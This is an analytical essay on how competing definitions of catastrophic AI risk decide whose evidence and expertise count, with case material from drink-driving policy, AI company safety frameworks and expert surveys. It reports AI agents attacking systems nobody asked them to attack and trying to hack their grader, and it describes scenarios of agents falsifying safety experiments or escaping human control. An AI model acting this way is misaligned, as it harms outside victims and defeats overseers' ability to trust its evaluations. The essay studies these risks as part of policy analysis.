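# How the definition of catastrophic AI risk decides who counts as an expert

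## How defining a problem gives some people authority over it

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will do harm on a very large scale, for instance by helping someone kill many people, bringing down essential services, or escaping human control. Companies, governments and researchers use the phrase to mean different things. Some mean AI systems that take over the work of building better AI systems. Others worry about a person using a chatbot to make a biological weapon, AI-run attacks on computer networks, or slower damage to jobs, politics and social life.

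These differences affect where people look for evidence. Measuring how much AI is speeding up research at an AI company requires that company's internal records, but anyone who can recruit novices and find a laboratory can test whether a chatbot helps them with laboratory work. The choice of danger may therefore also determine whom governments and the public have to believe. A focus on automated AI research may favour developers, the companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train the most capable models, because they hold the records needed to assess that danger.

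Political scientists and sociologists have studied this kind of effect since the 1950s, mostly on subjects far from computing.

### Choosing the conflict

In *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider (1957) argued that a modern society contains billions of potential conflicts but only a few can become important, because a great conflict draws attention and loyalty away from lesser ones. The worst threat to a cause is therefore that the public turns to some larger, unrelated quarrel and never gives the cause a hearing. Schattschneider concluded that "the definition of alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". Unlike college debating teams, political opponents can seldom agree beforehand on what to argue about, because whoever chooses the question has already decided whose grievances will count.

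AI has a dispute of this kind. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one manifesto-like text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects superhuman AI to wipe out humanity, wants global controls and an "off switch". The investor Marc Andreessen treats regulation itself as the danger. The Distributed AI Research Institute is concerned with people whom technology already harms, and wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems. Three texts are a small sample, but they show that the camps are answering different questions. People meeting to discuss how to contain a superintelligence would have little use for testimony about a biased hiring program.

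Some issues never reach a meeting. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) calls the practice of limiting decisions to "safe" issues by influencing a community's values, myths and procedures "nondecision-making". A researcher who studies only votes and rulings will miss it, because the excluded issues never come to a vote. Schattschneider had already described the simplest method, which is to provide no arena for a conflict or no public agency with the power to act on it. For example, if no public body may inspect an AI company's research records, officials never have to decide what those records mean.

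Bachrach and Baratz also distinguished power from authority in a way that fits evidence unusually well. Under power, people comply because they fear a penalty. Under authority, they comply because the demand seems reasonable by their own values, and it is enough that the person making it *could* give good reasons if asked. If a police officer wants to come into your house, you probably open the door because you assume the officer has grounds. If the officer has none, the authority was false, and whatever you do next is a response to the officer's power. Authority is conferred by other people, who can withdraw it, rather than by the badge or the gun.

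Evidentiary authority, the standing that makes other people treat someone's evidence and judgement as settling a question, works the same way. A company that announces a finding but withholds the data is asking readers to assume that the reasons for the finding exist and would hold up.

### Causal stories and closed groups

Problem definition is the choice of what a public problem consists of, what causes it and who should solve it. Rochefort and Cobb, in *Politics of Problem Definition* (1994), treat it as a lasting conflict over where problems come from and what they mean. The political scientist Paul Cairney summarises their discussion of the 1992 Los Angeles riots in *Punctuated Equilibrium* (2011). The explanations offered at the time included police racism, weak immigration controls, a breakdown of law and order, the failure of 1960s anti-poverty programmes, Republican neglect of race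 relations and a "poverty of values". The explanation a commission accepted would affect whose evidence it sought, so a commission that blamed police racism would ask for police files, while one that blamed a poverty of values might consult a clergyman.

Deborah Stone, writing in *Political Science Quarterly* (1989), called such explanations causal stories. *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter, sets out the four kinds of cause Stone identified. An accidental cause, like a hurricane, is nobody's fault. An intentional cause is somebody's deliberate act. Mechanical and inadvertent causes fall between these two. In a mechanical cause, someone's intentions work through a machine or through people who follow orders. In an inadvertent cause, a deliberate act has results that nobody wanted. Campaigners try to move a harm out of the accidental category and into one of the others, because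 someone can be held responsible for a harm with a human cause. Stone added that people use causal stories to name both who caused a harm and who should fix it, so whoever explains the harm is often also saying who has the skill to repair it.

Changing the story about a problem can also change which evidence is needed and who can supply it. Cairney cites Stone's example of racial discrimination in the United States. An older test required proof that a person intended to discriminate, and that proof lay in the person's own thoughts and files. A later test required only statistical evidence that chance could not have produced the overall pattern of selection, which a statistician working for the other side could produce from counts of who applied and who got in. *Narrative and storytelling*, a chapter in a book on evidence-based policy, argues that "stories are prior to evidence". Until people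 agree on the story, they do not know which evidence they need or how to judge it.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values. On whether AI threatens human existence, optimists and pessimists differed mainly over causes and forecasts. Definitions played a distinctively larger part in the argument about AI and human relationships. The study counts a premise as definitional only if it concerns what a word means. Problem definition in Rochefort and Cobb's sense also includes the causal story, the part that Stone described, so the guests who disagreed about causes were still disagreeing about how to define the problem. The study also found that speakers left about 40% of their definitional premises unstated,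 compared with about 9% of their factual ones. One podcast's guests don't represent experts in general, but leaving definitions unstated is a familiar habit.

Once a definition of a problem is widely accepted, a group can use it to keep control of policy on that problem. Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, call this a policy monopoly. A closed group controls a policy area, supported by institutional rules about who may take part and by an image of the issue that most people accept. Where both supports hold, the group can dismiss anyone who wants radical change as "uninformed, irresponsible, or dangerous". Cairney adds that insiders keep outsiders uninterested by saying that the problem is mostly solved, or by presenting it as dull or as so technical that only specialists could contribute.

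Outsiders who cannot break into such a group take their case elsewhere. Baumgartner and Jones call this venue shopping, where a venue is any institution that can make a binding decision on the matter, such as a court, legislative committee or state government. American environmental groups that kept losing before a federal regulator went to members of Congress who had not been involved before. Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which gave the groups better access to the courts, and a new federal agency followed. American nuclear power is the standard case of a policy monopoly that critics broke up this way.

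The definition of a problem can change who has authority over it even when the facts stay the same. Smoking affects health, but it also affects jobs and tax revenue. Governments that focus on health restrict tobacco, while those that focus on the economy support the industry. Doctors give the important testimony when smoking is treated as a health matter, but the finance ministry is more likely to do so when it is treated as an economic one. Agenda setting, the process by which some problems and some versions of them get official attention while others do not, depends heavily on which side of an issue people are looking at.

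### Who counts as an expert

Governments that do not understand an issue ask people who do. Peter Haas, a political scientist, argued in 1992 that these experts often belong to what he called an epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field who share beliefs about what causes what, what counts as proof, and what policy should achieve. Haas had earlier studied the effort to clean up the Mediterranean. Marine scientists and ecologists brought coastal governments data and also a much broader definition of the problem, persuading them that it included pollution from rivers and cities as well as oil from tankers. The governments whose ministries these scientists had joined became the strongest supporters of controls.

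In 1983, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn used the term "boundary work" for scientists' efforts to distinguish science from other activities. His best example is John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist and public lecturer. Tyndall presented science as practical and based on experiment when he was competing with the clergy, but as theoretical and pursued for its own sake when he was competing with engineers. Both descriptions were partly true, and each excluded the rival he faced at the time. People can easily draw similar boundaries around expertise on AI risk. One person can say that only people who have trained a large model understand the risk, while another can say that anyone paid by a company that trains such models lacks credibility.

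Sheila Jasanoff's *The Fifth Branch* (1990) examines the scientific committees that advise American regulators on chemicals and drugs. Jasanoff found that the advisers could not just supply facts and leave policy to officials, as they were supposed to, because they had to judge which studies were good enough and how much evidence was enough. A regulator who asks for more proof before restricting a chemical is making a policy choice, even if the committee calls it a scientific one. The advice had the most influence when scientists and officials had quietly agreed on where science ended and policy began.

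Some scholars want scientists to help define policy problems more often and more openly. Wellstead, Cairney and Oliver observe that scientists who feel ignored usually respond by supplying more evidence, as if policymakers merely lacked information. They argue that policymakers often have not settled what the problem is, and that scientists should help them define it. This is sensible advice for a university chemist, and it also fairly describes what an AI developer does when it publishes a safety policy listing the dangers it will measure.

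### Drunk drivers or dangerous cars

The sociologist Joseph Gusfield devoted *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981) to a single case. He wanted to know why Americans so readily thought of drunk drivers when they considered road deaths.

A fatal crash has many causes. Suppose a driver leaves a roadside bar at midnight after five whiskies, misses an unlit bend, hits a tree, and dies because a rigid steering column is pushed back through the front seat. The causes include the alcohol, the unlit bend, the tree, the steering column, and the bar's having a large car park but no bus stop. If any one of these had been different, the driver might have lived.

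Gusfield distinguished causal responsibility, a belief about what produced the harm, from political responsibility, a view about whose job it is to do something about it. People can agree that steering columns kill and still hold that drivers should drive better. Gusfield used the term "problem ownership" for a group's recognised power to define a public problem and say what should be done about it. In the mid-twentieth century, the National Safety Council, the car makers and the insurance companies dominated American discussion of road deaths, and they talked chiefly about careless drivers.

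According to an encyclopedia entry on *Drinking and Driving*, Gusfield saw behind the drink-driving laws the figure of "the killer drunk", a person of bad character who has done something much worse than break a traffic rule. If the problem is defined this way, the decisive evidence is alcohol in the blood, and the experts are toxicologists, police officers with breath-testing machines, doctors who treat alcoholics, and judges. In the early 1960s Robert Borkenstein, who had invented the Breathalyzer, led a study in Grand Rapids, Michigan, that compared the breath of drivers who had crashed with that of drivers who passed the same places at similar times and had not. The study, which didn't need a car company's permission, found that the risk of a crash rose steeply with the amount of alcohol.

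If the same road deaths are instead defined as a problem with the car, the questions become whether the door latch holds, what the driver's chest hits, and how far the front of the car crumples before the passenger compartment does. Engineers and trauma surgeons can answer these questions, and people with access to the manufacturer's own test files can answer them better. Ralph Nader, a lawyer, made the case against the manufacturers in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). William Haddon, a physician, treated injury as energy that reaches the body faster than the body can stand, which makes the car a sensible place to intervene no matter who was at fault. In 1966 Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars, and Haddon ran the agency that wrote the first ones.

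Barry Schwartz, in a review reprinted by SlugBooks, notes that Gusfield did not deny that alcohol contributes to crashes or that something should be done about it. Gusfield objected that researchers and lawmakers had picked one true cause out of several, for partly moral reasons, and then presented the choice as a finding. He argued that even the research reports relied on metaphor and rhetoric to do this. Researchers do not often examine their own work this way. In *Making visible the politics and ethics of alcohol policy research*, Moore (2017) still described Gusfield's book as an exception in a huge literature.

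The later history of drink-driving shows that people can own a problem without having evidentiary authority over it. Candy Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980 after a drunk driver killed her daughter. The group's members held no special evidence, but it took over much of the public argument on the strength of their losses. Gusfield had by then written a whole book about people who identified drink-driving as a major social problem, so the Communication Initiative cannot be right that hardly anyone did before the group arrived.

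The car makers, by contrast, lost authority under the new definition, even though they held some of the best evidence. The definition had made them suspects, and outsiders could get their own evidence because anyone with enough money could buy a car and crash it. Haddon went on to lead a research institute, funded by insurers, that ran such tests, and by the end of the 1970s the federal government was publishing crash-test results for ordinary buyers. Outsiders can buy access to an AI model in much the same way, but they can't buy access to the research process inside its developer.

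### The claim, and what would count against it

Four definitions of catastrophic AI risk compete for official attention. The first concerns AI research automation, the use of AI to do part or all of the work of designing, building and testing AI systems. The fear is that this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still, faster than people can check the results. This definition describes a process that would bring other dangers closer and, unlike the others, specifies no weapon or victim. Under the biological definition, AI gives someone the help they need to make and release a dangerous pathogen. Researchers call the improvement a person gets from using a model "uplift". Under the cyber definition, AI finds and exploits weaknesses in computer systems, either for a human attacker or by itself. The widest definition includes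 social harms such as mass unemployment, manipulation and discrimination, which may build up without any single disaster.

According to this argument, people who adopt a definition commit themselves to a threat model, a specific account of how AI would cause a catastrophe, including who or what acts, by what steps, and with what result. Every threat model has some step that people are unsure about, and evidence about that step decides the dispute. People who have that evidence gain authority because everyone else depends on them for it.

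| Definition of the danger | The uncertain step | Decisive evidence | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research automation | Is AI speeding up AI research, and by how much? | Internal records of staff time, experiments, computing power and unreleased models | Developers |
| Biological weapons | Does a model get a novice further than other sources would? | Controlled trials with and without the model | Anyone with a laboratory, volunteers and access to the model |
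| Cyberattack | Can a model break into a defended network? | Tests on simulated networks, and the records of real attacks | Governments, security firms and victims |
| Wider social harms | Is AI causing the harm, or is something else? | Employment figures, surveys, court files | Statistical offices, universities, courts |

If the claim is right, we would expect developers to have the most authority in the first row and the least in the last. The middle rows are less clear-cut than they look. For example, a good biology trial requires the unrestricted version of a model, which the developer can refuse to give outsiders.

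Two kinds of result would count against the claim. First, researchers with only public models and public data might manage to estimate how fast AI research was accelerating, and governments might rely on their estimates. The developers' records would then no longer be decisive. This evidence would be stronger if internal records that came out later matched the estimates. Second, lawmakers and journalists might defer to developers as much on pathogens and unemployment as on research automation. In that case the definition makes no difference, and the explanation for the deference must be something developers have under any definition, such as money, talented staff or the models themselves.

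The direction of influence is also uncertain. Defining the danger as research automation may give developers authority, or people may define it that way because they were already listening to developers, who know the subject best. Developers did not start with control of the agenda everywhere. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) classified 74 opinion articles about AI published in leading Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. Academics had written 31 of them, people from companies 15 and politicians 14. But writing an opinion article takes no inside information, so Swedish professors could lead the public debate without being able to say how quickly a company's experiments were running.

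However, as the car makers' case shows, a company can hold evidence that everyone needs and still find that nobody believes its account of it. Being able to bargain over access to the evidence gives the company leverage, but not authority in Bachrach and Baratz's sense.

For that reason it helps to distinguish between holding evidence, interpreting it and acting on it. Holding evidence means possessing it or being able to get it. Interpreting it takes skill and usually something to compare it with. Acting on it takes the power to change a law, stop a product or refuse a licence. With drink-driving, different people did each of these. Hospitals held the blood samples, but no one thought this entitled them to decide the drink-driving laws. The laboratory results meant little until Borkenstein's team had measured drivers who did not crash. Legislatures set the limit and judges applied it.

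A developer keeps the records of its own research, employs many of the people who can interpret them, and decides whether to train the next model. Reforms tend to shift only one of these three roles. A regulator might have the legal power to stop a release but no records on which to base the decision. An outside assessor working inside the company might read and understand everything but still need the company's consent to publish.

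## Who defines the danger as automated AI research

The idea that machines might take over the design of machines is much older than any company founded to build one. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, presented it at two American conferences in October 1962 and January 1963. His paper, usually dated 1965, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), who quotes this passage in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the argument relies on each new machine designing a better one in turn.

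Good's paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and it does not present such a machine mainly as a danger. It does set a condition, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. Anyone could assess the argument by thinking about it, because Good had no measurements and there were no company records to request.

The idea has since become much broader. Good's machine had to outdo everyone at everything, so a helpful coding tool would not have qualified. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and includes cases where the gains soon fade. If partial automation counts, people have to ask how much of the work AI does and how much it speeds the work up. A company can find the answers in its own code and accounts, but Good's readers could not have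 worked them out by reasoning alone.

### From a red line to company thresholds

In 2024 a group of scientists from several countries, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, proposed a red line against any AI system improving itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. They did not say what would count as approval. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, tried to make the idea more usable after a two-day workshop with 20 participants. They came mostly from nonprofit groups and universities in the United States, China and Canada.

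They described two risks. The first is automation itself, because people lose track of how their systems are made, and AI agents with aims of their own could falsify safety experiments or use the company's computers for unauthorised research. The second is speed, because governments may not notice a new capability until it is too late to prepare for it, and a stolen system might keep improving after the theft.

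Each half has a threshold. A developer crosses the first when giving up its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. Outsiders can easily understand this test but have no way to run it. An AI system crosses the second if it could, within about a year, improve itself or another system enough to kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions, with help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. Clymer and colleagues describe both thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action".

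By then several developers had put research automation into their own safety policies. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework describes the danger as "misuse of models capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress", which might lead to the unsafe attainment or spread of other powerful models. In Deborah Stone's scheme, "misuse" is an intentional cause, since somebody does the wrong thing with a model. In the workshop's version, there may be no human culprit. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets a threshold at a model that helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, measured against what those researchers got done in 2024. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. These are sensible things for a company to watch, but only OpenAI knows how much its researchers got done in 2024, so adopting this threshold also made the company the main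 source of evidence on whether it had crossed it.

### Anthropic's account of its own work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in June 2026, defines recursive self-improvement more strictly than Ord does, as an AI system's ability to design and develop its own successor with no human help. The essay says this has not happened and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. The danger it names is that people could lose control of AI systems. Today's models occasionally behave in ways their makers did not intend, and such faults might become more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors.

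Some of the evidence is public. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In March 2024 the best Claude model could complete tasks of about four minutes. The figure was about an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. Other researchers can examine METR's method, try their own tasks and argue about the trend. But Favaro and Clark, who work at Anthropic, say that public tests cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that "we need direct evidence from within AI companies like Anthropic" to know this. Their position comes close to saying that a focus on research automation favours developers.

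The internal evidence covers both engineering and research.

| What Anthropic reports | How it got the figure | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026 | Software that attributes lines of code to their author | Nothing, because the code is private |
| Engineers added 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | A count of lines | Nothing, because the counts are private too |
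| Research staff thought that AI multiplied their output by about 4 | A poll of 130 employees in March 2026 | The survey method, which Anthropic published |
| Claude made a piece of training code about 52 times faster, against about 3 times a year earlier | The same test on each new model | A similar test, on any model the reader can use |
| Claude proposed a better next step than a researcher had taken in 64% of cases | Another Claude model judged 129 moments from past work | Nothing, because the work sessions are private |

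Anthropic is fairly candid about the weaknesses. It says that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and that staff probably overestimated how much the models helped them. In the 129 moments in the last row, the researcher had taken a wrong turn, which made the human easier to beat. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Readers have to trust the company for these corrections as well as for the original figures.

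One experiment is easier to judge because a university could afford to run a similar one. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed roughly 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Repeating the experiment would show that AI agents can do a piece of research, but not how much of Anthropic's research they do.

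The essay also gives reasons it might be wrong. Choosing which problems to work on may be the part of research that matters, and models may never learn to do it well. Speeding up one stage can also just move the delay to another, as Anthropic found when its staff could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it. The company thinks AI will most likely do most of the development work while people set the direction. It says people outside AI companies should help decide how to respond.

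### The case for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He wrote that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry, whereas Anthropic had said in June that "we are not there yet". Both statements can be true, because the June definition required a system that builds its successor alone, while the September one required only a growing contribution. A reader who missed the change might think that the industry had met the June definition over the summer.

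Amodei's second reason was an incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei thought that within six to twelve months, a more capable group with similar faults might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Nobody can check that forecast yet, but the incident had a victim outside OpenAI, and researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation of what the agents did. For the first reason, which concerned research automation, Amodei referred readers to statements from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is harder for outsiders to verify.

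In November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". The law would make a developer wait before using a new model to help build its successor. Anthropic has meanwhile adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research, the work of making models more able.

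Ord's mathematics helps to explain what a wait could do. The usual models of recursive self-improvement start from the equation

dA/dt = kA^r

where A is the capability of AI, k is a constant, and r sets how strongly present capability feeds into further improvement. If r equals 1, capability grows exponentially. If r is greater than 1, the curve climbs to infinity by a particular date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, since some limit would intervene first, but the curve might describe a period of very fast growth. Ord shows that growth of this kind requires the "generation time", the time it takes to go once round the loop, to shrink rapidly towards zero. If every round must last at least some fixed time, the curve can't reach infinity by any date, however large each improvement is.

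A compulsory wait would set such a minimum. It would still permit an enormous jump from one model to the next, so its value would depend on whether people could learn enough about the new model during the wait. It isn't obvious that 14 days would be enough. Outsiders also couldn't tell whether Anthropic had kept its promise without embedded evaluators of the kind Amodei proposed in September. Those evaluators would still have to decide which experiments count as capabilities research.

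Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture its regulators when it calls for rules. The accusation has some force here, because a company that defines a danger, measures it and drafts the remedy has most of what Gusfield called problem ownership. But a company trying only to protect its position would be unlikely to delay using its best model. Neither point is evidence of whether AI research is speeding up.

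### Inside and outside the companies

Many researchers worried about research automation before Anthropic published these essays. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had previously. Nine were at universities, five of them as doctoral students, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits. The interviewers asked how AI would speed up AI research, what companies would do with systems that could do that research, how the risks compared with other AI risks, and what rules might help.

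Twenty of the 25 put research automation among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most saw it as making other dangers worse. "It just speeds up other threat models," said a researcher at a nonprofit. Six mentioned the power it might give to whoever achieved it first.

The study is better evidence of how its participants reason than of how many researchers agree with them, so the figure of 20 out of 25 needs some care. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed to talk. They found seven participants by searching for papers that used phrases such as "recursive self-improvement", eight through conference workshops on related subjects, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. They did look for people who disagreed, but someone who has written a paper on recursive self-improvement and will spend an hour discussing it probably thinks it matters.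 Participants also answered nine questions about research automation before the one comparing it with other risks, so the subject was fresh in their minds.

Company and university researchers differed most over how hard the remaining steps would be. Those at companies mostly saw a clear path, with models getting steadily better at coding and then at research. University researchers were more divided, and several thought that AI would need a conceptual breakthrough. One doctoral student doubted that current models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can tell beforehand which ideas will do so. Exceptions included a professor who saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work.

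The two groups also described different attitudes to recursive improvement among their colleagues. Every company participant said that colleagues regularly discussed it, often with their leaders' encouragement. One student said that people who raised the subject at universities risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". One former company researcher thought that insiders believed in fast progress because they had watched it happen and had seen earlier objections fail. Company participants also said that believers tend to leave universities for companies, and more sceptical participants pointed out that companies have investors to impress.

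Insiders' testimony deserves considerable weight if they are confident because of what they have seen, but much less if companies mainly attract and reward people who were already confident. The interviews cannot show which explanation is right, because both would produce the same answers.

### The joint paper

A year later, some insiders and outsiders endorsed the same argument. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has 22 authors. Three have won the Turing Award: Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto. Four list posts at companies: Jakub Pachocki at OpenAI, Eric Horvitz at Microsoft, and Jack Clark and Anton Korinek at Anthropic, though Korinek is also a professor at the University of Virginia. The others come mainly from universities and policy institutes.

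People who define the danger as automated AI research use "intelligence explosion" to mean AI speeding up progress so much that years of it happen in months or less. In their account, AI systems act as additional researchers, so better systems make the research workforce larger and faster, and that workforce then produces better systems. They fear that society would have too little time to adapt, that people would lose control of AI systems, and that a state or company far ahead of the rest could escape the usual checks on its power.

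The paper gives more attention to what might prevent this than its title suggests. Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Experiments need computing power, models need data, and some tasks may resist automation. A large training run can also take three months or more, much longer than Anthropic's 14 days. To assess the first obstacle, Chan and colleagues use a quantity called the returns to research effort. When AI does all the research, progress accelerates if this quantity is above one and fades if it is below one. Ho and Whitfill used historical data from three areas of AI to estimate values between 1.2 and 1.9. If the value stayed in that range and no other obstacle slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

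Ho and Whitfill made this estimate from the historical record, which weakens the claim that only developers can supply the decisive evidence. But their result is very uncertain, and according to Chan and colleagues, a better one would require knowing how companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Nobody outside the companies has enough data to say whether the computing power needed for useful experiments has to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If it does, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an explosion.

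The paper concludes that much of the needed information will exist only inside the companies. It asks governments to consider requiring reports on the extent of automation, the pace of progress and incidents involving internal AI systems, and to fund measurement by outsiders. The academics who signed it have in effect agreed that they lack the evidence to settle the question they raise.

The agreement between insiders and outsiders is also less independent than it looks from the list of names. Clark co-wrote Anthropic's June essay, and Korinek commented on a draft of it. The joint paper relies on what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report about themselves to show how much is automated now. It repeats the 80% figure for code and adds Anthropic's report that AI did 1% of the company's research and development work under only general human oversight in March 2026, and 26% by August. These figures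 are still the companies' own even though academics signed the paper, but the signatures do show that people with no stake in Anthropic find the reasoning good enough to act on.

### Too much alarm, or too little

Some critics think the loop will never amount to much. The AI researcher François Chollet argued years ago that constraints on self-improvement and diminishing returns rule out an explosion. Two of the 25 people whom Field and colleagues interviewed clearly rejected the premise that AI could recursively improve itself, and 16 interviews included some technical doubt about explosive growth. One company researcher objected to the idea that somebody will get the loop to work on a single day, because AI already helps with research and its contribution is growing gradually.

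Ord accepts that the loop could be dangerous but thinks the most extreme growth is harder to reach than recent models imply. In the standard equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity by a fixed date. Under a slightly different equation, such as dA/dt = A log A, growth is still faster than exponential but stays finite at every date. The forecast of infinity therefore depends partly on the form of equation economists happened to choose. A reader can check this algebra by hand, and no company's records could refute it, though they might show how quickly the generation time is falling.

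Others have reason to suspect that companies are showing too little. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear view, half expected developers to reserve models that can do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected them to release such models to the public. (The study's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for those who expected the most advanced models to stay increasingly inside companies or governments.) The most common reason given for keeping such a model internal was that releasing it would help competitors. A company with that concern would also want to keep quiet about how well the model worked. Chan and colleagues complain that companies' voluntary reporting is incomplete and uneven. Ord adds a theoretical reason why models of AI progress could also err on the low side. Many of them count only improvements in efficiency, which let more copies of an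 AI system run on the same computers, and leave out improvements in how intelligent each copy is.

Companies could therefore have reason to exaggerate how far they have automated AI research, to impress investors, or to understate it, to keep a lead. Sceptics and alarmed outsiders need much the same evidence, which could prove either group wrong. If a developer published how its experiments scale, the results might show that the feedback loop is weak, but publication would also confirm that everyone else had depended on the developer for that evidence.

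### A list of 24 dangers

The mix of experts changes when the question isn't about research automation. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to judge 24 kinds of risk between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Among those who gave an employer, 102 worked at universities and only nine, or 4%, at leading AI companies. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance.

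The study counts an outcome as catastrophic if it involves more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or equally grave damage to something like democracy or privacy. This definition is far broader than human extinction. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after pilot testing showed that some risks already cost more than that every year.

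| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Estimated chance of catastrophe within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

These estimates assume that governments and companies take no new measures. They average the personal judgements of people who rated only the risks they knew about and who may have volunteered because they were worried. The differences in severity are too small to be strong evidence for which risk ranks first.

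Research automation is not one of the 24 categories. It appears only as "AI development" in the definition of dangerous capabilities. That category ranked first, but it covers eight abilities, including cyberattacks, situational awareness, deception, persuasion and weapons development, and nobody can say how much each one contributed to the score. One expert raised recursive self-improvement in comments on competition between developers, and another in comments on AI systems that pursue their own goals, but they could not rate it separately on the form.

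Saeri and colleagues took their categories from an earlier project that sorted 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. Research automation may be hard to place on such a list because it causes harm through other risks. If an AI system designed by AI helped someone release a pathogen, the deaths would count under weapons. However, competition between developers also causes harm through other risks, and it has its own category and ranks in the top five. Schattschneider's point about the definition of alternatives applies to questionnaires too, since a survey with different categories could have shown whether a panel with few company employees shares the companies' concern.

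Another of the panel's results complicates the claim that developers' standing depends on the definition. When asked who was responsible for addressing each risk, the experts gave developers of general-purpose AI high ratings for nearly all 24, from false information to cyberattacks. They gave similarly high ratings to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Outsiders thus expect developers to deal with almost any danger from AI. But "responsible" in this study combined having a duty to act, having the skill to act and having helped to cause the harm, so a high rating doesn't show that the experts would trust developers to judge how serious a danger is.

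### Whether one danger crowds out the others

Critics have long argued that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention away from harms that AI is already doing, and that this suits the companies responsible. Their worry resembles Schattschneider's point that a larger conflict can crowd out a smaller one. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, about its present harms or about its benefits, while a control group read none. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

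Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, which people thought more likely than catastrophe regardless of what they had read. In the second experiment, which gave the critics some support, those who read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants.

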